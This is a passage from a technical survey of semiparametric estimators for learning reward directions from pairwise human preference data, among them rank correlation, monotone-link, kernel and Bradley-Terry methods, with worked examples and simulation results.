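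They also measured how often intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the true direction. With 100 clusters of each kind, the results for these two designs and for one without clustered noise were:

| Clustering of the noise | Normal approximation | Ordinary bootstrap | Modified bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.8% | 99.3% |
| Moderate | 80.5% | 81.5% | 98.3% |
| Strong | 91.5% | 85.4% | 96.6% |

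The normal approximation's coverage was too low because it ignored the cube-root term, even though it used the true variance of the clustered part. The modified bootstrap follows the method of Cattaneo and colleagues but assigns random weights to whole annotators and whole prompts instead of single comparisons. It overestimates the cube-root term by about 26%, which makes its intervals somewhat too wide in these designs. Its coverage was 95.0% and 93.5% in the other two designs with clustered noise. The figures for the ordinary bootstrap use intervals that correct for asymmetry in the resampled estimates. Symmetric intervals from the same resamples covered the true direction 97% to 99.6% of the time.

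How much clustering matters depends on how annotators differ. If they differ only in how careless they are, each annotator's noise still has a median of zero. If the noise for each prompt also has a median of zero, the estimator behaves as if all the comparisons were independent and converges at a cube-root rate in their total number. If annotators have different tastes, the number of annotators limits the precision. Collecting more comparisons from the same 100 people then helps less and less, so it is better to recruit new annotators.

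Two of Chiang and Rafi's assumptions fit preference data badly. The first is that every annotator judges every prompt, whereas in practice each usually sees only a small share. The second is that the features keep varying continuously once the prompt is fixed. This might be roughly true if the language model writes a fresh pair of responses for each annotator, but it fails if all annotators judge the same stored pair. Each prompt then contributes a single feature difference, and averaging over annotators no longer smooths the prompt's part of the score. If prompts also have quirks that the features miss, the argument behind the cube-root rate suggests that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of prompts, however many annotators judge each one.

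## The maximum rank correlation estimator

Maximum score uses only the sign of each predicted reward difference. Under the common-link restriction, the size of the difference also matters, because response a should win more often where its advantage is larger. *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model* (Han, 1987) introduced the maximum rank correlation estimator, which uses this information.

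Take one comparison that response a won and another that response b won, and call the two a pairing. A pairing is concordant if the predicted reward difference w·X is larger in the comparison that a won. The estimator chooses the direction w with the most concordant pairings:

maximise Σ 1{w·X_i > w·X_j} over all i that a won and all j that b won,

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The number of pairings doesn't depend on w. Dividing by it gives the share of pairings in the right order, which is the AUC with a's wins as the positive cases. For binary choices, Han's estimator therefore maximises AUC, as Kallus points out.

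In this example, the earlier weights of 3 on correct facts and 2 on worked examples compete with weights of 2 and 3:

| Feature difference (facts, examples) | Annotator's choice | Index with weights (3, 2) | Index with weights (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | a | 11 | 9 |
| (1, 0) | a | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | b | 2 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | b | −5 | −5 |

Both directions predict three of the four choices correctly, so they tie under maximum score, but rank correlation separates them. With weights (3, 2), all four pairings are concordant and the AUC is 1. With weights (2, 3), the third comparison, which b won, has a higher index than the second, which a won, so only three pairings are concordant and the AUC is 0.75.

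Many preference datasets list the chosen response first, so every label is the same and there are no pairs with different labels to count. Kallus describes a version that avoids this by adding a copy of each comparison with the responses swapped and the label reversed. If s is the predicted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, two comparisons are concordant when s_i + s_j > 0. A pair can therefore be concordant even if one prediction is wrong, as long as the other is right by a larger margin. Kallus recommends this version because it "essentially gets double the data for free", but any gain is probably limited to small samples. If the order of responses is random, the swapped copies add no information about the direction, and the large-sample variance stays the same.

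The mirrored version also assumes that annotators have no position bias. If the data record which response came first, the original version is safer, because a bonus of c points for the first response changes the link from F(t) to F(t + c), which is still increasing and so preserves the ordering of the choice probabilities. The maximum score estimator would need an extra weight for position.

### Why the true direction has the highest AUC

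Suppose a wins one comparison with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6. The chance that a wins the first and b the second is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance of the reverse is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. In all other cases the two comparisons have the same winner and don't form a pairing. Giving the first comparison the higher index therefore earns 0.32 concordant pairings on average, against 0.12 for the opposite order. In general the difference is

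P₁(1 − P₂) − P₂(1 − P₁) = P₁ − P₂,

so it is always best to give the higher index to the comparison with the higher choice probability. Under a common link, the true direction does this for every pair of comparisons. No other direction can have a higher AUC in unlimited data.

A rival direction could still tie with the true one. Fan, Han and colleagues (2019), in *On Rank Estimators in Increasing Dimensions*, use conditions that rule this out:

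- The noise is independent of the features.
- At least one feature meets the support condition, so its difference can take any real value.
- The weight on that feature is fixed at 1, which sets the scale.

The requirement that the feature can take any value is stronger than necessary. *Essays on the Econometric Theory of Rank Regressions* (Subbotin, 2008) replaces it with a local condition. Within some small range of the index, the other features have to vary in every direction, and the choice probability has to rise with the index. Unlike with maximum score, this range doesn't have to include pairs whose two options are about equally likely to be chosen.

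With discrete features, several directions may share the highest expected AUC. Shin and Todorov (2021), in *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, note that the true direction is still among them, but that the set can include directions the choice probabilities rule out. In the earlier example with feature differences of (1, −1) and (−1, 2), a wins both kinds of comparison equally often, so the ratio of the example weight to the fact weight must be 2/3. Ranking one of two equally likely wins above the other doesn't change the expected number of concordant pairings, so the estimator doesn't use this equality. Even the mirrored version only restricts the ratio to between 0.5 and 1.

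### Why the error shrinks at the root-n rate

The sample AUC is a step function of the weights, like the maximum score objective. But Sherman (1993) proved in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* that the estimator still converges at the root-n rate and has a normal limit.

Maximum score compares every index with zero, so turning the direction by a small angle d flips a few predictions and leaves the rest unchanged. Rank correlation compares each index with the indices of all the other comparisons, which are spread over the whole range. Turning the direction by d changes how almost every comparison ranks against a fraction of the others, and that fraction is of order d. Each comparison's average contribution to the objective therefore changes smoothly, by an amount of order d.

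The noise in the average of n such changes is of order d/√n, as in logistic regression. The expected loss is still of order d², because a share d of pairings reverse and each reversal adds a difference in choice probability of order d to the loss. The error therefore shrinks at the same rate as in logistic regression.

*Moment Maximal Inequalities for U-processes*, a course handout on Sherman's work, sketches the proof. The proof writes the sample objective as the sum of its expected value, an average over single comparisons of a smooth function of the weights, and a remainder that depends on pairs of comparisons. Near the true direction, the remainder is small compared with 1/n, so the estimator behaves as if the objective were smooth. The estimator's variance is approximately V⁻¹ΔV⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the expected objective at its peak and Δ is the variance of a single comparison's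 contribution to the slope.

For the earlier example with two normal features and normal noise, this formula gives a standard deviation of 2.7 degrees at 1,000 comparisons and 0.087 degrees at a million. Here the estimator is far more precise than maximum score, and not knowing the link makes it only slightly less precise than maximum likelihood with the correct link.

Sherman showed that in binary choice the estimator still doesn't reach the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance that regular estimators can achieve when the link is unknown. It falls short because it doesn't weight comparisons ideally. A small change in the estimated direction reorders a comparison only relative to others with nearly the same index, so comparisons with common index values count more than those with rare ones. The ideal weight depends instead on how informative the choice is, measured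 by the slope of the link divided by P(1 − P), where P is the choice probability.

Subbotin proves that a suitably weighted version of the estimator reaches the bound. The best weights depend on the unknown link and on the distribution of the index, so the analyst has to estimate both first. Weighting is rarely worth this extra work. In the example with normal features, the unweighted estimator's standard deviation is only about 5% above the bound. The loss from not weighting can be larger when the noise has a bounded range and its density drops abruptly to zero at the ends, as with uniform noise.

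Subbotin also proves that the ordinary bootstrap gives valid margins of error, unlike for maximum score, so neither the estimate nor its margin of error requires a bandwidth. In his simulations with 200 observations and noise a tenth as large as the signal, however, bootstrap tests that should have rejected the true value 5% of the time rejected it 25% to 34% of the time. This happened because many resamples gave exactly the same estimate, which made the estimate look too precise. With 1,000 observations, the rejection rates were about 3% to 4%.

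### Computing the estimate

One can count the concordant pairings by sorting the comparisons from lowest index to highest, adding up the ranks of those that a won, and subtracting m(m + 1)/2, where m is the number of a's wins. With weights (2, 3), a's wins in the table rank 2nd and 4th from the bottom, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 concordant pairings. For a million comparisons with wins split evenly between a and b, sorting takes roughly 20 million steps, whereas a direct count goes through 250 billion pairings.

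Finding the best direction is harder, for the same reasons as with maximum score. Shin and Todorov also use integer programming, but with a 0-or-1 variable for each pairing instead of each comparison. A small example with three pairings has eight combinations of values. Assuming that one particular pairing is concordant leads to a solution with two concordant pairings. Assuming that it is not gives an upper bound of 1.92, so the solver can stop after two linear programs instead of eight. However, a thousand comparisons split evenly need 250,000 variables, against 1,000 for maximum score. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives a limit on how far its best solution could be from the optimum.

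Smoothing the rank objective is more practical for large datasets. Han, Ji and colleagues (2015) do this in *A Provable Smoothing Approach for High Dimensional Generalized Regression*, much as Horowitz smoothed the maximum score, although here smoothing isn't needed to improve the rate of convergence.

*Linearized Maximum Rank Correlation Estimation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces the step with the difference w·X_i − w·X_j itself. The best direction is then the average feature difference where a won minus the average where b won, multiplied by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. For binary choices, ordinary least squares gives the same direction. This direction is correct only under a restriction on how the features vary together, which normally distributed features satisfy and the original estimator does not need. *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for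 Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* (2026), which uses rank correlation to correct predictions about customers who buy nothing, suggests the formula as a quick substitute or starting point for the full search.

### Many features

Sherman's result holds the number of features, p, fixed as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Fan and colleagues let p grow too. If p/n goes to zero and further regularity conditions hold, the error is of order √(p/n), the same as for linear regression. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and a million comparisons, √(p/n) is 0.064.

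Margins of error are a bigger problem. The normal approximation in their theorem requires p to grow more slowly than about n^(1/6), which is only 10 at a million comparisons. The condition is only sufficient, but their simulations suggest it can't be relaxed much. Even with two free weights, intervals based on the normal approximation needed about 400 observations for satisfactory coverage. A developer could therefore get a useful direction from thousands of features without having a reliable margin of error for it.

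When features outnumber comparisons, the analyst has to assume that only a few features matter. Han, Ji and colleagues do this to predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA, with hundreds of candidate proteins and data from only 50 to 100 cell types. Shin and Todorov limit the number of features directly. If at most s features besides a compulsory one may have nonzero weights, the expected shortfall in the share of correctly ordered pairs is of order √(s·log(max(p, n))/n), so p can be far larger than n. The assumption that few features matter may suit a long list of interpretable features, but it is harder to justify for a language model's internal states, where a single quality of a response may be spread over many coordinates.

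Even with enough data, the maximizer may be hard to find. Khan, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating High Dimensional Monotone Index Models by Iterative Convex Optimization*, consider rank objectives difficult to use with more than a few features, and avoid them by estimating the link as well.

### When the noise depends on the features

The estimator still converges to the true direction when some annotators are careless and others careful, as long as this variation is unrelated to the features of the responses they see. The choice probability is then an average of several increasing links, which is itself an increasing link.

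The estimator fails when the noise level depends on the features, as with the confusing legal analyses and clear factual answers described earlier. Suppose accuracy and style matter equally, and their feature differences are independent standard normal variables. Suppose also that the better of two responses wins 90% of the time when they differ more in accuracy than in style, but only 60% of the time when they differ more in style. The maximum rank correlation estimate then converges to a direction that gives style about 0.35 times the weight of accuracy, which is 26 degrees from the true direction. Lowering the weight on style raises the AUC because it moves the less predictable comparisons towards the middle of the ranking.

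The maximum score estimator converges to the true direction in this example because the better response always wins a majority. With a million comparisons, its slower convergence would matter much less than a bias of 26 degrees.

If the noise depends mainly on the type of prompt, one can count only pairings within a type, such as poetry with poetry. Each type can then have its own link, while all types share the same weights. Fan and colleagues analyse a related estimator, which gives more weight to pairs of observations with similar values of a chosen variable to remove that variable's unknown effect on the outcome. Restricting the pairings discards information about how the types compare, and it doesn't help if the noise still varies with the features within a type. Maximum score can serve as a check. If its estimate differs from the rank correlation estimate by more than sampling error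 can explain, the noise probably depends on the features.

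## Estimators that learn the link along with the reward

The rank correlation estimator does not estimate the link. Other estimators fit the link and the direction together, which gives predicted choice probabilities as well as a ranking and can make the estimated direction more precise. These methods rely on the single-index structure, meaning that under a common link, the choice probability depends on the feature difference X only through the reward difference. For any candidate direction w, one can therefore fit a curve to the annotators' choices as a function of the predicted reward difference w·X. The estimate is the direction whose curve fits the choices best.

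Ichimura (1991), in *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models*, motivates the estimator by considering comparisons that share the same index. If w is the true direction, these comparisons have the same choice probability, so their choices differ only because of noise. If w is wrong, their true reward differences vary, which adds to the variation in the choices.

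In the earlier example, the two features are independent and normal, and the normal noise is as large as the reward difference. Suppose y is 1 if the annotator picks a and 0 if they pick b. The average squared distance between y and the best curve is 0.167 for the true direction, 0.210 for a direction 45 degrees away and 0.250 at a right angle, where the index does not help predict y. The best curve for a wrong direction averages the link over many reward differences, so it is flatter than the link. At an index one standard deviation above zero, the height of the best curve is 0.84 for the true direction and 0.72 at 45 degrees.

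### Cosslett's monotone link

Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, chooses w and F together to maximise

Σ [y log F(w·X) + (1 − y) log(1 − F(w·X))].

This is the likelihood that logistic training uses, except that F can be any distribution function. Its curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.

For a fixed w, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best F. It sorts the comparisons by index and starts with each label as its own fitted value. Wherever a fitted value is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two into a block and gives the whole block its average label. It repeats this until the values never fall. With a weight of 3 on correct facts and 2 on worked examples, six comparisons might give:

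| Feature difference (facts, examples) | Index | Annotator's choice | Label y | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | −4 | b | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | a | 1 | 1/3 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | b | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | b | 0 | 1/3 |
| (2, −1) | 4 | a | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | a | 1 | 1 |

The labels in the second and third rows fall from 1 to 0, so the algorithm merges them into a block with value 1/2. Because 1/2 is higher than the 0 in the fourth row, that row joins the block and lowers its value to 1/3. The likelihood of the six choices is then 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. With weights of 2 and 3, the labels in order of the index are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The algorithm merges the first five into one block with value 2/5, and the likelihood is only 0.035. Six comparisons are too few to determine the direction, though, and weights of 1 and −1 fit better than either pair.

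Cosslett proves that the estimates of the direction and the link both converge to the true values. The method needs no bandwidth, but its likelihood depends on w only through the order of the indices, so it is piecewise constant, like the maximum score and rank correlation objectives. Gradient methods therefore can't maximise it.

Its rate of convergence is also uncertain. Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2016), in *Current status linear regression*, study a model closely related to binary choice, in which each observation has its own known threshold. They report that the best rate proven for Cosslett's type of estimator was the cube-root rate, and that nobody knew whether it reached root-n. The fitted curve has an error of order n^(−1/3), which seems to leave an uncertainty of order n^(−2/3) in the average log-likelihood. Turning the direction by a small angle d lowers the expected log-likelihood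 by order d², so this argument shows only that the error in the estimated direction is at most of order n^(−1/3).

Groeneboom and Hendrickx get around this by keeping the monotone curve but no longer maximising the likelihood. For each w they fit the curve F̂ by pooling, and then look for the w at which

Σ X · (y − F̂(w·X)) = 0,

so that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the features. Because F̂ changes in jumps, the sum may skip over zero, and they accept any w where it changes sign. An error of order n^(−2/3) in this equation does no harm, since sampling noise of order n^(−1/2) is larger. The estimator therefore converges at the root-n rate without any smoothing. In their simulations it also had a clearly smaller variance than the maximum likelihood version.

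*Score estimation in the monotone single index model* (2017) covers a wider class of models that includes binary choice. *Profile least squares estimators in the monotone single index model* (2020) replaces the search for a sign change with a minimisation, which removes the need to prove that one exists. The new estimator has the same large-sample behaviour and still needs no tuning.

### Smooth links

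Ichimura fits the curve by local averaging. The predicted probability for comparison i is

P̂_i = Σ y_j K((w·X_i − w·X_j)/h) / Σ K((w·X_i − w·X_j)/h), with both sums over j ≠ i.

Here K is a bell-shaped function, so comparisons with a similar index get the most weight, and the bandwidth h determines how similar they have to be. Comparison i is left out because, with a tiny bandwidth, each label would otherwise be predicted from itself. The estimator chooses the w that minimises Σ (y_i − P̂_i)², excluding regions where comparisons are too sparse for a reliable average.

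At least one feature with a nonzero weight must vary continuously. Discrete features are allowed, but the ranges of the index at their different values must overlap enough for us to compare the curves. The link must be smooth and not constant. It doesn't have to increase, so the method identifies the direction only up to sign. An analyst who believes that better responses win more often can pick the sign that makes the curve rise.

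Ichimura proves that the estimator converges at the root-n rate and is asymptotically normal. It isn't the most precise estimator, because it weights all squared errors equally, even though a choice with probability 0.5 is much noisier than one with probability 0.95. Weighting each squared error by the inverse of its variance, 1/[P(1 − P)], fixes this, provided the local averages use the same weights. Ichimura treats these weights as known, but in practice they depend on the unknown link.

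Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, avoid the need for separate weights by returning to the likelihood. They put a local average P̂ in the place of Cosslett's monotone curve and maximise

Σ [y log P̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − P̂)].

One of the logarithms diverges if a fitted probability reaches 0 or 1. *Estimates of derivatives of (log) densities and related objects* (2020) reports that Klein and Spady prevent this by trimming the data and adding a small constant that depends on the sample size. Their estimator converges at the root-n rate, has a normal limit and reaches the efficiency bound for an unknown link. In their simulations, it was only modestly less precise than maximum likelihood with the correct link.

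The direction w can converge at rate n^(−1/2) even though the link converges more slowly, because the link is refitted whenever w turns. At the true direction, a small turn therefore changes a comparison's fitted probability only to the extent that its features differ from the average among comparisons with the same index. These deviations average zero at every value of the index. An error in the estimated link depends only on the index, so its product with the deviations also averages zero, leaving only the squared error of the link. If that error is of order n^(−2/5), as is usual for a smooth curve, its square is of order n^(−4/5), which is negligible next to n^(−1/2).

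Choosing the bandwidth is the main practical difficulty. Klein and Spady's theory requires a bandwidth between the orders n^(−1/6) and n^(−1/8), which for a million comparisons is between 0.10 and 0.18, up to a constant factor. It also uses a kernel that takes some negative values to reduce bias. Groeneboom and Hendrickx show that an ordinary kernel with a bandwidth of order n^(−1/5) also works. They drop all comparisons whose fitted probability is below a small fixed cutoff or above one minus that cutoff. This loses a little precision, but a small enough cutoff brings the variance as close to the efficiency bound as desired.

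In *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund (2025) describe the original estimator as very difficult to implement and poor in small samples, and propose a more numerically stable version. In *Efficient Estimation of Semiparametric Models by Smoothed Maximum Likelihood*, Cosslett (2005) instead smooths the likelihood, which makes it easier to maximise over the unknown noise distribution and gives efficient estimates. Kallus adapts both the monotone and the plug-in likelihoods to language-model policies.

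### The cost of not knowing the link

In *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-free Estimators of the Binary* (Cosslett, 1987), the bounds for an unknown noise distribution are set against those for a known one, to show how much information is lost. The formula is easiest to read with two features. Let t be the true reward difference and let V be the feature difference measured at a right angle to the true direction. Turning the direction by a small angle d changes the index by about d·V. Write

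q(t) = F′(t)² / (F(t)(1 − F(t))),

which measures how informative a choice is at a reward difference of t. For a weight vector of length one, the information about the angle in each comparison is at most E[q(t)·V²] if the link is known, and E[q(t)·Var(V | t)] if it isn't. The large-sample variance of the best estimator is one over n times the information.

The second expression includes only the part of V that can't be predicted from the index. If V were a function of t, changing the direction would change every index by an amount that depended only on t. Changing the link slightly could have the same effect on the choice probabilities, so we could not distinguish the two changes from the data.

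With independent normal features, t carries no information about V, and the expressions are equal. In large samples, the direction can then be estimated as precisely without knowing the link as with it.

The loss of precision is larger when the index t predicts V nonlinearly. For example, longer answers might tend to be slightly better when the gap in quality is small but worse when it is large. Suppose V has no linear trend in t, but t still predicts 20% of its variance, with comparisons weighted by q. The information then falls by 20% and the standard deviation rises by 12%. If t predicts half the variance, the standard deviation rises by 41%.

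Discrete features are the extreme case. If each distinct feature difference V has its own index value t, then t determines V and the information is zero. Requiring the link to increase can still confine the direction to a cone, but it can't make an estimator converge at the root-n rate.

The formula can also give an infinite answer. With uniform noise, q grows without limit as choices approach certainty, and Groeneboom and Hendrickx found signs in simulations that the error then shrinks faster than the root-n rate. This is another reason to drop comparisons with extreme fitted probabilities, since a few nearly certain choices could otherwise dominate the estimate.

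### Average derivatives

Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, estimate the direction of β without searching over candidates. If the choice probability is F(β·X), its gradient with respect to X is F′(β·X)·β. With weights of 3 on facts and 2 on examples, the choice probability rises 1.5 times as fast with facts as with examples, whatever the starting point. Any weighted average of the gradients is therefore proportional to β, and gives its direction unless the average is zero.

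Estimating the gradient of an unknown function at every point is hard, but a good choice of weights makes it unnecessary. Let f be the density of the feature differences. Weighting each gradient by f and integrating by parts gives

E[f(X) · gradient of P] = −2 · E[y · gradient of f(X)].

The right-hand side contains only the labels and the density f. The estimator replaces f with a kernel estimate that leaves out the comparison being evaluated, then averages over all comparisons. The result is a weighted average of slopes, (y_i − y_j) divided by the difference in a feature, over all pairs of comparisons, with little weight on pairs that are far apart. Computing it takes about n²/2 steps for n comparisons and can't get stuck in a local maximum.

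The estimator converges at the root-n rate and has a normal limit, but only under strict conditions. All features must be continuous, none may be a function of the others, and their joint density must fall to zero at the edges of its range. The link must be smooth but need not increase everywhere. The estimator averages locally over all the features rather than along a single index, so with k features and n comparisons, the bandwidth h must shrink slowly enough that n·h^(k+2) grows. For ten features and a million comparisons, this means a bandwidth above roughly 0.32, up to a constant factor. Averages that wide are biased, and removing the bias requires a kernel with more negative parts as k increases. The method is practical for a few continuous scores, such as ratings of accuracy and clarity, but not for a language model's internal states.

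### Using the swap

None of these four methods was designed for paired comparisons, which, unlike other binary choices, have the symmetry F(−t) = 1 − F(t) because one of the two responses has to win. The fitted curve in the table of six comparisons violates this symmetry. It puts the probability that response a wins at 1/3 when the index is 3, although a response with a higher reward should win at least half the time. Adding a swapped copy of every comparison before pooling restores the symmetry. The fitted probability is then 1/2 everywhere between −3 and 3, 0 at −4, and 1 at 4 and above. The likelihood of the original six choices falls from 0.148 to 0.125 because the constrained curve can't fit the noise as closely.

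For a smooth link, the symmetry leads to a simple formula. *Estimates of derivatives of (log) densities and related objects* points out that the choice probability depends on the ratio of two densities, that of the index among a's wins and that among b's wins. With swapped copies, each is the mirror image of the other. Let s be the predicted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let g be the density of s. Then

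F̂(t) = g(t) / (g(t) + g(−t)).

If 88 comparisons have s close to 2 and 12 have s close to −2, the estimate of F(2) is 0.88. The formula works directly on datasets that always list the chosen response first.

An estimator that leaves out a comparison must also leave out its copy, because the copy always has the opposite label and, in a close call, nearly the same index. Margins of error should be based on n comparisons, not 2n. The copies help here mainly by making the fitted link more stable. As with rank correlation, they don't make the direction more precise in large samples, and they mislead if annotators favour one position.

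### Fixed lists of responses

So far, features have related the rewards of different responses to each other. When annotators compare a fixed list of responses without features, each response has its own unknown reward, so the number of unknowns grows with the list. Each pair also has a single reward gap, so there is no continuous variation to trace out the link.

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by assuming that a continuous variable also affects each choice. For language models, this variable could be the randomly drawn bonus described earlier, paid here for choosing *a*. The bonus must be unrelated to the noise, and it must vary widely enough to outweigh any combination of reward gap and noise. The noise must have mean zero and the same symmetric distribution in every comparison.

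Suppose the bonus is uniform between −5 and 5, in the same units as the reward. Score each comparison 0 if the annotator simply followed the bonus, 10 if they picked a despite a negative bonus, and −10 if they picked b despite a positive one. With a reward gap of 2 and no noise, annotators pick a despite a negative bonus whenever it lies between −2 and 0. This happens in a fifth of comparisons, so the average score is 2, which is the gap. Symmetric noise adds mistakes in both directions, and they cancel on average. In general, the score is

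(y − 1{bonus > 0}) / (density of the bonus).

Ordinary least squares then turns the scores for all pairs into one reward per response.

An analyst who only observes the bonus variable has to estimate its density with a kernel. Song and colleagues choose the bandwidth by checking how well the estimated density recovers artificial shifts of known size. An experimenter who draws the bonus already knows its density and doesn't have to estimate it.

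With a fixed number of comparisons for every pair, the error in each reward shrinks like one over the square root of the number of responses. The weights on any other variables converge faster, with an error of order one over the number of responses, because every comparison helps to estimate them. In simulations with 101 items, normal noise and one comparison per pair, the estimated rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.28, which is large given that the true rewards ran from 0 to 0.92. With three comparisons per pair, it fell to about 0.16. The 95% intervals covered the true values between 93% and 97% of the time.

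Song and colleagues also compared the average error for an item with a true reward of 0.46:

| Noise | Kernel least squares | Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Logistic, standard deviation 1 | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Skewed mixture, standard deviation 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Standard logistic | −0.07 | 0.01 |

The Bradley-Terry errors come mainly from the wrong scale rather than the shape of the link, since the noise in the second row is exactly logistic. The fitted model fixed the weight of the continuous variable at 1 and assumed standard logistic noise, whose standard deviation is 1.8. Ordinary logistic training lets that weight vary, which would correct the scale, so the comparison exaggerates the harm that a wrong link does there.

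The method in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) needs no extra variable. It first fits ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards. It then fits a monotone link to the reward differences by pooling adjacent violators, with the swap symmetry built in, and joins the fitted points with straight lines. It continues by alternately refitting the rewards and the link. No update increases the training error, but once the link is no longer logistic, refitting the rewards can end in a local optimum.

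Too many updates cause overfitting, so Yamasaki chooses their number by cross-validation. In simulations with a Cauchy link, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly than the logistic function, a single update of the link usually predicted new pairs best. That update keeps the Bradley-Terry rewards and corrects only the probabilities. With 25 comparisons per pair, the full method raised the rank correlation with the observed results by about 0.01. Yamasaki attributes the better ranking to ties, since the fitted link can be flat around zero, which leaves close pairs tied. Ties are less useful in best-of-n sampling, where the developer has to pick one response anyway.

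*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) estimates only the choice probabilities, without a reward. It assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that the options can be ranked so that if a is above b, a beats any third option at least as often as b does. This assumption is weaker than a shared link. In one of the paper's examples, car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, while car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 always beats car 4. These probabilities violate the quadruple condition, so no reward with a common link fits them. They can arise if buyers always choose the more economical car when the difference in fuel use is large, and otherwise choose the more comfortable one.

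Assuming only strong stochastic transitivity, instead of a known link, barely reduces precision. With n items and one comparison per pair, the best possible mean squared error of the estimated probabilities is of order 1/n under a known, well-behaved link. Under the weaker assumption, it is the same up to a factor of log²(n). If annotators see only a share p of the pairs, both errors grow by a factor of 1/p. Shah and colleagues prove that if we assume only that majorities follow a ranking, as the median restriction does, no estimator can do much better in the worst case than one built on no assumptions.

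The estimator that achieves the near-optimal rate has to find the best-fitting set of probabilities across all n! possible rankings, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm exists for it. A fast alternative puts the comparison results in a table with a row and a column for every item, then shrinks the table's singular values to remove the weaker patterns. Its worst-case error is of order 1/√n. For 100 items, that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the near-optimal estimator, ignoring constants and logarithms.

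In their simulations, a model with a normal link fitted data from a logistic link well, because the two curves are similar over the range that mattered. The model failed when the better item won 90% of the time regardless of the gap in reward. Its error then stayed constant as the list grew, while the singular-value method's error kept falling. A shared link that is flat on either side of zero would fit these data exactly, so the model failed here because it assumed the wrong link shape, not because it assumed a reward.

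Estimated choice probabilities are enough for some of the uses described earlier. They give a ranking for best-of-n sampling and the probability of beating a reference response, which Fu and colleagues use as a training signal. Unlike a reward model, they cover only the responses on the list.

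## When logistic training finds the right direction anyway

Logistic training is simpler and faster than any method that learns the link. When the link isn't logistic, the harm it does depends on how the features vary together, which pairs annotators compare and how flexible the reward is.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Suppose annotators pick response a over response b with probability P, and the fitted model predicts Q = σ(r(a) − r(b)). The expected logistic loss on this pair is

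−P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q) = H(P) + D(P, Q).

H(P) is the loss from predicting P exactly, and no reward can reduce it. D(P, Q) = P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − Q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. With unlimited data, logistic training therefore finds the reward that minimizes the average divergence between the true probabilities and its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that this average weights each pair by how often annotators compare it.

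A simulation with 16 items tested this by distorting a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model fitted them, but the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the fitted reward and the closest model's reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.07, whereas it reached 0.03 with undistorted probabilities.

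If the link is wrong, the choice of pairs can change the fitted direction. Take the earlier reward with weight 3 on correct facts and 2 on worked examples. Suppose the better response wins 60% of the time at a reward gap of 1, 80% at a gap of 2 and 90% at a gap of 3. The log-odds are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20, which are not proportional to the gaps, so the link isn't logistic. The true ratio of the example weight to the fact weight is 0.67, but logistic training gives:

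| Feature differences (facts, examples) in the data | Fact weight | Example weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| (0, 1) and (1, −1) | 1.79 | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| (1, 0) and (1, −1) | 2.20 | 1.79 | 0.82 |
| All three, equally often | 2.00 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

In every row except the top one, the learned reward is higher for four extra examples than for three extra facts, although the true values are 8 for the examples and 9 for the facts. With only two kinds of pair, the model fits the choice probabilities perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the data.

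Real datasets cover different trade-offs too. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear rewards on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback, 78% after training on SHP, and 74% and 75% after training on two safety-focused datasets. A lack of relevant comparisons and a wrong link could both contribute to these gaps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

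### A condition on the features

Logistic training finds the true direction under any common link if the features vary together in a simple way. Let t = β·X be the true reward difference. The condition is that the average feature difference among comparisons with the same t is proportional to t:

E[X | t] = c·t for some fixed vector c.

For example, if pairs with a reward difference of 2 differ by 0.4 facts on average, pairs with a reward difference of 4 must differ by 0.8.

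To see why this is enough, take any candidate weights w. Under the condition, the average of w·X at a given t is a multiple of t, so we can write

w·X = a·t + W,

where a is a number and W averages zero at every t. Under a common link, the annotator's choice depends on the features only through t. W therefore moves the predicted gap up and down without helping to predict the choice. Because the logistic loss is convex, Jensen's inequality says that this movement can only raise the average loss:

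E[loss at a·t + W | t] ≥ loss at a·t.

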